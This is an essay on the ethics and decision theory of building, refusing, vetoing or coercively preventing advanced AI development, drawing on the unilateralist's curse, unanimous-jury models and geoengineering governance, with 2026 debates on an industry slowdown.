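# Building AI, refusing to build it, and stopping others: whether action and restraint are symmetrical choices about humanity's risk

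## Building, refusing, vetoing and stopping others: four choices

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may endanger everyone on Earth, but it may also protect them from other dangers. A company or government that builds it risks the lives of people who had no say. Defenders of fast development often answer that refusing to build it does the same, because a world without advanced AI stays vulnerable to pandemics, war and disease for longer. The strength of this argument depends on what the refusing party does and whether its refusal determines if advanced AI gets built.

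Suppose five developers, A to E, can each build a powerful AI system. The system might cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. It might also prevent catastrophes, for example by stopping an engineered virus before it spreads, or by helping governments resolve a crisis that would have ended in nuclear war. Each developer can build the system alone, and a single system would both endanger and protect the whole world. All five mean well, but they disagree about whether building it is worth the risk.

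A can act unilaterally by building or deploying advanced AI on its own judgment, with consequences for everyone. B, C, D and E may all think A is making a terrible mistake, but refusing to build AI themselves does not remove A's system from the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a similar case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, in which any of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one decides for it, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree. The paper calls the resulting bias the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can settle a matter alone, the one with the most extreme estimate decides the outcome.

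A can refuse to build, slow down or pause. Each of these is unilateral restraint as long as the others remain free to continue. If C builds an AI system in March, the world will have one then even if A holds off.

A might instead hold a veto, the power to prevent the project even if B, C, D and E all want it. For example, every design might need a chip that only A makes, or the five might have signed a treaty under which nobody builds until all of them approve. If A withholds the chip or approval, the system doesn't get built.

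If A has no such power, it can pursue the same result by lobbying for a ban, getting its government to impose sanctions, sabotaging the other data centres or threatening force. This is coercive prevention. Unlike a veto, it requires A to overcome the others, who may resist, cheat or move abroad, and to keep overcoming them. After stopping its four rivals, A may shut down its own project too, or it may carry on and launch alone, which would be unilateral as well as coercive.

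A's refusal to build AI blocks nothing while B can go ahead, so what holds for a veto need not hold for a refusal. People call refusing, vetoing and coercing "restraint" because in each case A seems to be on the side of caution. Bostrom and colleagues also partly merge these choices when they treat "unilateral spoiling or abstinence" as the original problem with the sign reversed. That is right for their examples, such as a committee that cannot meet unless every member turns up, or a treaty that takes effect only when all signatories ratify it, because there a single abstention works as a veto.

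### The risks and benefits on each side

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of damage from which humanity's prospects could never recover. Even a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

AI risk is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, existential or not. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control and bioterrorism could plausibly lead to human extinction. A society could probably recover from economic disruption, however painful.

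The size of the risk may depend on who builds the AI. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, which works well enough for sulfate aerosols. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects that assumption for AI. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they are willing to hold one back, so it is a mistake to treat the chance of disaster as fixed. He has an obvious interest in this view because he heads a company that presents itself as careful. But the point seems right, and it complicates the case of the five developers. If E is reckless and bound to build, A's decision may matter much more for whose AI the world gets than for whether it gets AI at all.

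AI might also reduce some dangers, among them engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the impact of a large asteroid. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could advise on the likely results of world-scale decisions, help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons, provided it does what its makers intend. But AI could also help a terrorist make biological weapons, so it is not obvious whether it would raise or lower that risk.

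These other dangers also differ in timing. Together they form a background risk, a yearly chance of catastrophe that lasts as long as the present situation does, while the danger of moving to advanced AI comes with the move itself. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom called this second danger step risk in *Superintelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord called it transition risk in *The Precipice*. Bostrom now compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The disease is unlikely to kill her on any one day, but the risk accumulates as she waits. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years. The comparison shows that waiting is dangerous too, but it leaves out the importance of the patient deciding for herself.

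Saving people who would otherwise die of disease and old age is a separate benefit. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. Better medicine might prevent many of these deaths, but they do not threaten humanity's survival. If a year's delay caused all of them, it would kill somewhat under one percent of the people now living. An existential catastrophe might kill everyone now living and prevent all future generations from existing.

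People disagree about how much possible future generations should count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also includes all possible future generations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the person-affecting perspective, and on that basis he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a note to the version he posted online, he warns that he left out the analysis of existential risk and that an overall verdict on timing would need to include other factors. Citing the paper as proof that delay raises existential risk is therefore a misuse of it.

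Refusing to build AI forgoes only the benefits that AI would have brought during the delay the refusal causes, whether in lower background risk or in lives saved. If someone else builds an equally good system on the same day, the refusal forgoes no benefits.

### When one actor chooses on humanity's behalf

Someone who acts on another's behalf normally has authority to do so, as a lawyer has from a client. Nobody has given A such authority. A chooses on humanity's behalf in a looser and more troubling sense when the outcome affects everyone, nobody else agreed to the choice, and A was decisive, meaning that the outcome would have differed if A alone had chosen otherwise. These conditions do not depend on motive, so a developer seeking profit can meet them as easily as one hoping to save the world.

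Even if all five developers voted to build, some eight billion people would not have agreed. Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote among those capable of undertaking an initiative as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but they raise doubts about who should vote and don't resolve them. In their example, two of three capable agents want to go ahead, while almost all of the millions who would be affected think it a bad idea. Such a vote also excludes anyone who judged the project bad early on and so never acquired the means to carry it out. With AI, those would be the developers who refused first. But no one has asked humanity whether it agrees to keep living with the background risk either, so the lack of agreement alone does not distinguish building from refusing.

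We can distinguish some of the choices by whether they decide the outcome. Each of A's four rivals will either build AI or not, which makes sixteen possible combinations. In fifteen of them, at least one rival builds, so the world gets AI whatever A does. A's refusal is decisive only when B, C, D and E all refuse too, in which case it keeps both the benefits and the harms of AI from the world. In the other fifteen, A still refuses without anyone's agreement on a matter that affects everyone, but A has not made the choice for humanity, because someone else has.

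The same count applies to building. If C is going to build anyway, A's launch does not decide whether the world gets AI either. A and C could then each truthfully say that the world would have had AI without them. This uncomfortable result is a reason not to treat decisiveness as the whole of responsibility.

A veto reverses the count. Compared with standing aside, blocking the project changes the outcome in all fifteen combinations where a rival would have built, but not where none would. Coercive prevention has the same effect if it works completely.

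| A's choice | What the other four can still do | When A decides whether the world gets AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral action | Build as well, but not undo A's launch | When none of them would build |
| Unilateral restraint | Build | When none of them would build |
| Veto | Nothing, until A relents | When at least one of them would build |
| Coercive prevention, with A also abstaining | Comply, resist or evade | When at least one of them would build and the measures work |

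The sixteen combinations are not equally likely, and if several rivals are eager to build AI, the one in which everybody refuses may be very unlikely. Even if A's refusal can't prevent AI from being built, the refusal might delay it by some months or change who builds it first, in which case A is decisive about the date or the builder.

Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Humanity goes without the benefits if the refusal prevents AI from being built, and an authoritarian state gets AI in the refuser's place if it doesn't. A critic who makes both charges against the same refusal has to explain why humanity would go without the benefits even though AI was built. A dictatorship might keep the benefits to itself, but that is a claim about how the state would behave and needs its own support.

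### The choices in the debate of late 2026

The question is under debate now because the heads of several leading developers want slower progress. Amodei called for it in September 2026, and Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. Opponents reply that delay causes deaths.

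Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, makes that reply with figures from hospitals. Johns Hopkins researchers ran an AI warning system for sepsis at five hospitals, and among flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, deaths from sepsis were 18.7% lower. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support, and the AI group had 29% more cancers detected with no rise in false alarms. These are good results, but they come from tools that clinicians already have and would keep if a developer declined to train its next and most powerful model. Newton, who runs a medical-records company, partly concedes this by asking advocates of a slowdown to write an exemption for medicine if they mean only the most advanced models. Amodei's proposal does concern those models. Slowing their development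 might deprive patients of future cures, but no trial has measured that loss.

Many supporters of a slowdown do not expect one company to manage it alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate pace. Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that everybody may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That risk falls on the company that slows down, and whether its restraint makes anyone else safer is a separate question. A voluntary agreement among all the developers would not be any of A's four choices, because each developer would bind itself, but the rest of humanity would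 still not be party to it.

According to Huamani, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia both accept unilateral restraint, in which a company sets its own pace, but they object to restraints that would bind other companies. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, and Huang sees no need for new laws.

Governments have already made limited use of the law to restrain developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that US export controls led to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being suspended for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These measures kept people from using finished models, and preventing a developer from building one would be a much larger step.

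Some proposals combine several of the choices. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, a research group. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If negotiations fail and China's leadership seems determined to race regardless, the group would support resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down. A government that followed all these steps would move from unilateral restraint to building, and perhaps also to coercive prevention, depending on how it tried to slow China.

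## Why one optimist is enough: the unilateralist's curse

Suppose the five developers are honest and equally competent, and each will launch its system only if it thinks that would do the world more good than harm. They will still launch harmful systems too often, because one favourable estimate is enough for a launch, and the most favourable of the five is also the most likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues describe this with a simple model.

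### The model and its numbers

Each of N actors can carry out the same project alone. The project's true value to everyone is V, which is positive if it does more good than harm. Nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error that is independent of the other actors' errors. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

Take a bad project, with V below zero. An actor mistakes it for a good one only if its error is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. One actor then holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The project happens unless every one of them holds back, so its probability is

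P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V = −1, so the project's harm is about the size of a typical error. F(1) is 0.8413, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8413^4, or 49.9%.

| Who can decide | Bad project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) never happens |
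|---|---|---|
| 1 actor | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 actors, either alone | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 actors, any one alone | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 actors, any one alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 20 actors, any one alone | 96.8% | practically 0% |
| 5 actors by majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who makes a large enough mistake, even though each member's judgement is no worse. If the same five actors, with the same estimates, decided by majority vote, the bad project would go ahead only 3.1% of the time, because at least three of them would have to make the mistake at once.

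The right-hand column shows why the problem is easy to miss. Five actors lose a good project only if all five underrate it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. If good and bad projects of this size are equally common, five well-meaning actors who each follow their own judgement gain an average of 0.21 per project. They would gain 0.47 by majority vote, and 0.34 by letting one of the five decide for everybody, even if that person were chosen by height, a rule that Bostrom and colleagues consider.

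These figures depend on how bad the project is compared with the size of people's errors. If V is −3, the chance that any of five actors goes ahead falls to 0.7%, because errors that large are rare. So large stakes alone don't make the curse severe. For advanced AI the stakes are enormous, but so is the disagreement about them, and informed people don't even agree on whether V is positive.

A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, each relies on its own estimate, and the highest bidder has probably paid too much. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than they think the field is worth. Unlike an overconfident bidder, who loses its own money, an overconfident unilateralist imposes the loss on everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who in 1859 released a dozen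 or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits went on to strip large areas of farmland.

### Setting a higher bar

Bostrom and colleagues respond with a principle of conformity. When several people are acting for the common good and any of them could act (or block) alone, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this by pooling what they know, or by deferring to a vote or an institution even if they still think it is wrong. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the next February produced guidelines.

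An actor who can't consult anyone can still require a higher estimate of the project's value before going ahead. In the model, the best threshold is 0 for a lone actor, 0.54 for each of two actors and 1 for each of four. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four actors carries out the bad project (V = −1) from 49.9% to 8.8%, but it raises the chance that all four pass up the good one from almost zero to 6.3%.

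The thresholds rest on strong assumptions. V follows a standard normal distribution, so good and bad projects are equally likely before anyone makes an estimate. The errors are independent and have the same spread as V. Every actor knows all this, knows how many actors there are, and expects the others to use the same threshold. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit in a note to the 2013 working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that real actors would start from different beliefs, share some of their information and be unsure how many others there are. No developer could use this model to calculate its own threshold, and the direction of the adjustment is much more certain than its size.

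The threshold of 1 also works only if all four actors adopt it. If one does and the other three go on as before, the bad project still happens 41.8% of the time.

Fewer errors would help too. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, considers ten organisations that each misjudge a difficult decision 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them acts on a mistake is 65%. If criticism from inside and outside reduced each organisation's error rate to 3%, the chance would fall to 26%.

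### What it means to be the only one

To set the bar more precisely, A should ask what it ought to believe if B, C, D and E all hold back, since its choice is decisive only in that case. It should do this even if it doesn't yet know what the others think.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works this out for a case with simple yes-or-no evidence. Suppose the project is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five developers privately receives a signal that is right 75% of the time. A's signal is favourable, which by itself makes the odds 3 to 1 that the project is good. But if every developer with a favourable signal launches, A's choice changes the outcome only when the other four all received unfavourable signals. Each of those divides the odds by 3, which brings them down to 3/81, or 1/27. The probability that the project is good is then 1 in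 28, or 3.6%. Unless missing a good project is at least 27 times as bad as carrying out a bad one, A should hold back, even though its own signal was favourable and it hasn't been told what the others received.

It does not follow that everyone should always abstain. If B, C, D and E abstain whatever their signals are, A learns nothing from their abstaining. A then has only its own favourable signal, which gives a 75% chance that the project is good, so it should launch. The others can reason in the same way, and if all of them launch on a favourable signal, the argument for holding back applies again.

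A stable answer lies in between. Each developer holds back after an unfavourable signal and, after a favourable one, launches with a probability that makes it indifferent between launching and not. That probability is about 43% for five developers and about 15% for fifteen. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved more generally that when identical actors can't communicate, the best strategy they can all share is also an equilibrium, meaning that none of them could improve the outcome by changing its own strategy alone. He added that they might do better if they could be assigned different roles.

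The numbers bear him out:

| How the five developers decide | Bad project goes ahead | Good project never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each launches on a favourable signal | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each launches on 43% of favourable signals | 43% | 14% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Careful reasoning removes much of the bias, so with very many developers, the chance that a bad project goes ahead levels off at about 42% instead of approaching certainty. But five brilliant reasoners who cannot talk to each other still make more mistakes overall than one of them would alone, and far more than they would by voting. The mathematics comes from work on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that can convict only unanimously, where a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty. They found that a larger jury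 can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

Real people may not reason this way. In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) explain the winner's curse by supposing that people predict what others will do but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. Laboratory evidence suggests that people make similar mistakes when one person can decide for everyone.

AI developers also have to work out why a rival has not launched. If A has a system ready in March and nobody else has launched one, the others may have judged it too dangerous, or they may not have one. Only the first possibility should worry A. The argument therefore applies best to a step that several developers could take and have visibly declined, such as releasing a model with a capability that the others have kept back. Similarly, a developer that moves long before its equally capable rivals has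 some reason to think it is moving too early, even if they all agree that the step should come eventually.

### Whether AI developers fit the model

The curse does harm only when V is negative. If building advanced AI would be good for the world, having many independent developers helps, because it makes it nearly certain that somebody will build it. The curse therefore can't show that AI is too dangerous to build, but it does show that one developer's sincere belief in the benefits is weak evidence for them when several others could have acted on the same belief and chose not to. People who are already confident, on other grounds, that V is positive will reasonably be unmoved.

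The model also assumes that all the actors share a goal, which AI developers may not. Suppose A cares only about people now alive, while B gives great weight to future generations. They could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a 5% chance of extinction is worth taking. B's reluctance then gives A no reason to doubt its own judgment of the facts. The outcome depends on the most permissive set of values in the group, and requiring stronger evidence before acting doesn't change that. This is arguably a worse problem than the one Bostrom and colleagues describe, because the others cannot even regard the result as a mistake in pursuing a shared goal.

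The 57.8% figure assumes that the five developers' errors are independent. But developers read the same papers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and run similar safety tests, so they will tend to be wrong together. If their errors were identical, five developers would behave like one, and the bad project would go ahead 15.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 41%. Partial correlation therefore weakens the curse without removing it, but it also weakens the remedies. A majority vote among developers who all make the same mistake is no better than asking one of them, and if they share an optimistic bias, even a single developer is likely to go wrong.

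The assumption about motives is the furthest from reality. AI companies want revenue and governments want power, and either motive can make a launch attractive to the launcher when it is bad for everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a race between two rivals in which this happens without any error of judgement. Whichever launches first takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer a catastrophe of harm D if it isn't. A rival that waits still suffers D, because the other launches anyway, so D cancels out when each compares launching with waiting. That leaves only the prize and the cost of building to weigh. Both may therefore rush to launch a system that they agree is likely to be disastrous, however large D is.

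The cancellation depends on the rival launching whatever the other side does. If one side could prevent both launches by waiting, D would count in full. But when the rival won't wait, requiring stronger evidence about V doesn't solve the problem, because neither side was mistaken about V.

Even a developer that cares only about safety can end up racing. Tan calls the extra motive a saviour premium, which is D multiplied by the difference between the developer's chance of launching safely and its rival's. If A thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and B's has 80%, launching first is worth a tenth of D to A. So the more A fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but that is a loose use of the term, because in the original model it doesn't matter who carries out the project. The two problems are similar, though,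 in that A and B may each hold the flattering belief that they are the safer one, and at least one of them must then be wrong.

Some people openly defend racing on these grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open, in which the careful companies accelerate, use their lead to make their systems safer, and release them just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that in practice this is the same as a nationalist race for dominance, since in both the racers think they are the good guys.

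The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, when he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he resolved to tell no one, but after war broke out he confided in colleagues because the Germans might be working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

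### The record of lone dissenters

History seems to be full of people who were right to act alone. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack. It argues that dissenters already face punishment, lost funding and pressure to be loyal, and that a general principle of conformity would be another obstacle to progress. It recommends arguing about a project's specific harms instead.

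Most of these cases don't fit the model well. Tubman and Schindler defied people with different goals, so those people's disapproval was no evidence that the two had misjudged the common good. Petrov didn't pass on an alarm that might have led to war, so he is an odd example to use against caution. Semmelweis fits better, but other doctors could test handwashing and give it up if it failed. And no historical record could include a lone initiative that ended humanity. The examples are still a fair warning about how people would use the principle, since institutions that want obedience will always claim to speak for the common good.

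Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good. In the 2013 version they admit, with some embarrassment, that it seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that we may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. Humanity may also have been lucky, since scientific initiatives resemble one another and what look like many separate successes may have been one large gamble on science that turned out well. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance.

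If humanity was lucky, it should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing the curse would make things worse wherever people are still too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this deference has faded in science, which now rewards whoever is first. It doesn't seem to be holding back AI developers much either. Martin argues in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though the heads of rival companies are asking for one.

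Bostrom and colleagues are less convincing about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They suggest that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported him. They may be right, but a determined unilateralist can usually imagine a larger group that would take his side.

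The best explanation for the good record of lone initiatives may be that other people usually get a chance to stop the bad ones. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on even if rival researchers would not, because the drug still faces years of trials, many designed to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he considered future AI to fit all three. On his account, A most needs to know before launching whether anyone could still stop the system if A turned out to be wrong.

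## When one objector is enough: the veto form of the curse

Suppose the five developers have signed a treaty under which nobody may launch until all of them approve. One developer who underrates a good project can now block it for everybody, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. They count it as part of the unilateralist's curse, "formally equivalent" to the original with the sign reversed, and illustrate it with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

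The UN Security Council provides real cases, since any of its five permanent members can veto any resolution that isn't procedural. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. Many vetoes only serve the national interest, but some may reflect an honest view of the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying that it would hinder peace talks.

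### The numbers with the sign reversed

The model needs only one change. A project goes ahead if all N estimates are above zero, so the probability that somebody blocks it is

P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − F(−V))^N

If a good project has V = +1 and the errors are the same as before, each developer approves it with probability 84.1%, and all five approve it with probability 0.8413^5, or 42.2%. The project is therefore blocked 57.8% of the time, the same rate at which five developers who can each launch alone will carry out an equally bad project (V = −1).

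Most decision rules lie between these two extremes:

| Approvals needed, out of five | Bad project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can launch) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 (anyone can block) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring four approvals instead of five saves more than two thirds of the good projects that a single veto would have blocked, and lets through very few bad ones.

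If the rule can't be changed, veto-holders can use their vetoes less readily. Armstrong notes that where many actors could each block a project, each should raise its estimate of the benefit. Under the same assumptions that gave the thresholds for launching, an actor should veto only if its estimate is below −0.54 when two actors hold a veto, and below −1 when four do. One of four veto-holders whose estimate is −0.7 should therefore approve a project it believes is harmful. Its veto matters only if the other three approve, and their approval is evidence that its estimate is too low. The stricter threshold prevents most vetoes of beneficial projects but lets a few more harmful ones through, a tradeoff similar to the one for launching.

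The mathematics implies that each actor should be reluctant to impose its own view on the others. Whether that means building less readily or objecting less readily depends on the decision rule, so the mathematics does not favour abstaining. When one builder is enough, an abstainer does not decide the outcome as long as somebody else builds, whereas an objector does decide it when everyone must agree and all the others approve. A critic who accuses a developer of spoiling AI for humanity merely because it declined to build is applying a result about unanimous decisions to a case where one builder is enough.

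The symmetry assumes that losing a good project is exactly as bad as completing a project whose harm equals the good one's benefit. If one mistake is easier to correct, the best rule moves away from a simple majority.

### Renaming the project

Any collective project can be described in two ways. If the project is "launch advanced AI", any of the five developers can carry it out alone. If the project is "keep the world free of advanced AI until 2030" and the pause is voluntary, all five have to cooperate, so any one of them can spoil it. A developer that launches is a unilateralist under the first description and a spoiler under the second.

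Only the wording has changed. If launching is worth −1, the pause is worth +1, and the 57.8% chance that somebody wrongly launches is also the chance that somebody wrongly spoils the pause, because these are the same event. A developer that launches therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it merely declined to join a pause. Whether the curse favors launching or waiting depends on what a lone dissenter can impose on the rest. Under a voluntary pause, one dissenter can launch AI when everyone else wants to wait, whereas a treaty that requires everyone's consent lets one dissenter block a launch that everyone else wants.

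A pause can also change from one form to the other over time. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto a resolution imposing a worldwide pause, so the rule favours building. But if the resolution passes with no end date, lifting the pause takes a second resolution, which any of the five could also veto, so the same rule then favours waiting. Negotiators who want a pause that no single member can prolong indefinitely would have to agree at the start on how it ends, for instance on a fixed date unless a majority renews it.

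Conditional offers work in a similar way. If each developer promises to pause only as long as the others do, E's refusal releases the other four. Such promises may be a sensible way to avoid losing a race, but they let the least cautious developer decide for the whole group.

### Unanimity and strategic voting

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's study of unanimous juries shows why requiring unanimous consent may protect less against a bad launch than it appears to.

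Suppose each of twelve jurors has private evidence that is right 75% of the time. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the jurors dislike both kinds of mistake equally. If each voted according to her own evidence, the jury would almost never convict an innocent person, but it would acquit 97% of the guilty.

But a juror whose evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If each of them is voting on their own evidence, eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and only hers points to innocence, so she should vote guilty too. Voting as if your vote will decide the outcome is called strategic voting. As with launching, the stable strategy is for her to set her own evidence aside only some of the time.

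In equilibrium, a juror whose evidence points to innocence votes to acquit about 18% of the time. The jury then convicts 17% of innocent defendants and acquits 43% of guilty ones. A jury of five would convict fewer innocent defendants, 14%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the chance of error approaches zero as the jury grows under any fixed majority rule except unanimity.

The five developers with a veto each are in the same position as the five jurors. The results are the same as for launching, but with good and bad projects swapped. A bad project goes ahead 14% of the time, compared with 0.1% if each developer vetoed whenever its own evidence was unfavourable, while the developers block 43% of good projects instead of 76%. Still, a government that relied on five independent vetoes to stop bad projects would get much less protection than it expected, because each developer with doubts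 would assume that the others would have objected if anything were really wrong.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies that in real juries, unlike in this model, failure to agree usually leads to a mistrial, and jurors talk before they vote. The paper adds each feature to the model separately and finds general conditions under which jurors can do no better than vote on their own evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer mistakes than any other rule.

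If a lone dissent leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, one juror can't decide the case against the other eleven. And jurors who can hold a straw poll first don't need to guess each other's evidence from the votes. An AI treaty could copy both features by having developers share their test results before voting, and by letting an objection send a system back for more testing instead of stopping it permanently. But rivals have more reason than jurors to hide what they know, so sharing would be harder to achieve.

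### Starting and cancelling: solar geoengineering

Economists have studied what happens when one country can start something that affects everyone and another can cancel it. One example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance with sulfate particles in the upper atmosphere. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year, which many countries could afford alone.

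Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the free driver. If each country can add particles and nobody can remove them, the free driver gets the temperature it wants and every other country gets a colder world than it wants. This happens even if no country makes a mistake, because the countries want different climates. If others could freely reverse the cooling, Weitzman expects anarchy with no settled outcome. He assumes they can't, because the cooling is difficult to reverse.

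Weitzman's remedy is a voting rule that weighs the harm of each kind of error. Suppose a unit too much cooling does three times as much harm as a unit too little. Weitzman proves that total harm is lowest if increasing the cooling takes three quarters of the votes and reducing it takes one quarter. The worse it is to overdo something, the larger the majority needed to do more of it, and in the extreme case everyone would have a veto. His proof assumes that harm is proportional to the size of the error in either direction and that the ratio of harms is the same for everyone, and he himself calls the proposal naive. But it gives a principled reason for choosing a rule between letting anyone act alone and giving everyone a veto.

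*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) analyses what would change if countries could cancel the cooling by neutralising the particles or releasing warming agents. Neither technology exists yet. In the model, each of two countries pays for its own interventions, and the temperature affects both.

Suppose a hot country wants 3°C of cooling and a mild one wants 1°C, and the model's other numbers are those Heyen and colleagues use in their illustrations. If only cooling is possible, the hot country cools the planet by 2°C and the mild one does nothing. If the mild country can also warm the planet, it does, and the hot country responds by cooling more. They end up with 2.8°C of cooling and 1.2°C of warming, for a net cooling of 1.6°C. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. The temperature is closer to what the mild country wanted, but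 both countries are worse off because of what they spend counteracting each other. Their combined loss, in the model's units, rises from 4 to about 7.

The threat of a clash can also bring the two countries to an agreement. If they share the cost of 1.8°C of cooling, their combined loss is only 2.9. The hot country does much better under this agreement than in a clash, and the mild one does slightly better.

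If they disagree more, the power to cancel may do lasting harm. Suppose the hot country wants 4°C of cooling and the mild one wants none. To avoid a clash, both would now accept either a moratorium on all intervention or a shared programme of cooling. The mild country prefers the moratorium, and Heyen and colleagues assume that it prevails in such a dispute. The combined loss is then 16, compared with 12.4 if the hot country had done what it liked. So a power to cancel can prevent one country from dominating the other and still leave the two worse off in total.

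The power to cancel is even less developed for AI, because nobody has a reliable way to neutralise a powerful system after copies have spread to many computers. Anyone who wants to block such a system would therefore have to act earlier, by denying its developer chips, money or legal permission.

### Who can block AI in 2026

A veto-holder who shares the developers' good intentions could do a lot of good. Suppose that any of the five developers can launch alone, but all of them need chips from one supplier, which makes its own independent estimate and refuses if it thinks the project is bad. The chance that a bad project (V = −1) goes ahead falls from 57.8% to 9.2%, while the chance of losing a good one (V = +1) rises from almost nothing to 15.9%. If the developers also needed a second supplier with its own veto, those chances would be 1.5% and 29.2%. If both mistakes are equally bad, one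 veto is much better than none, and two are somewhat worse than one. No supplier has such complete control, and those that come closest answer to governments.

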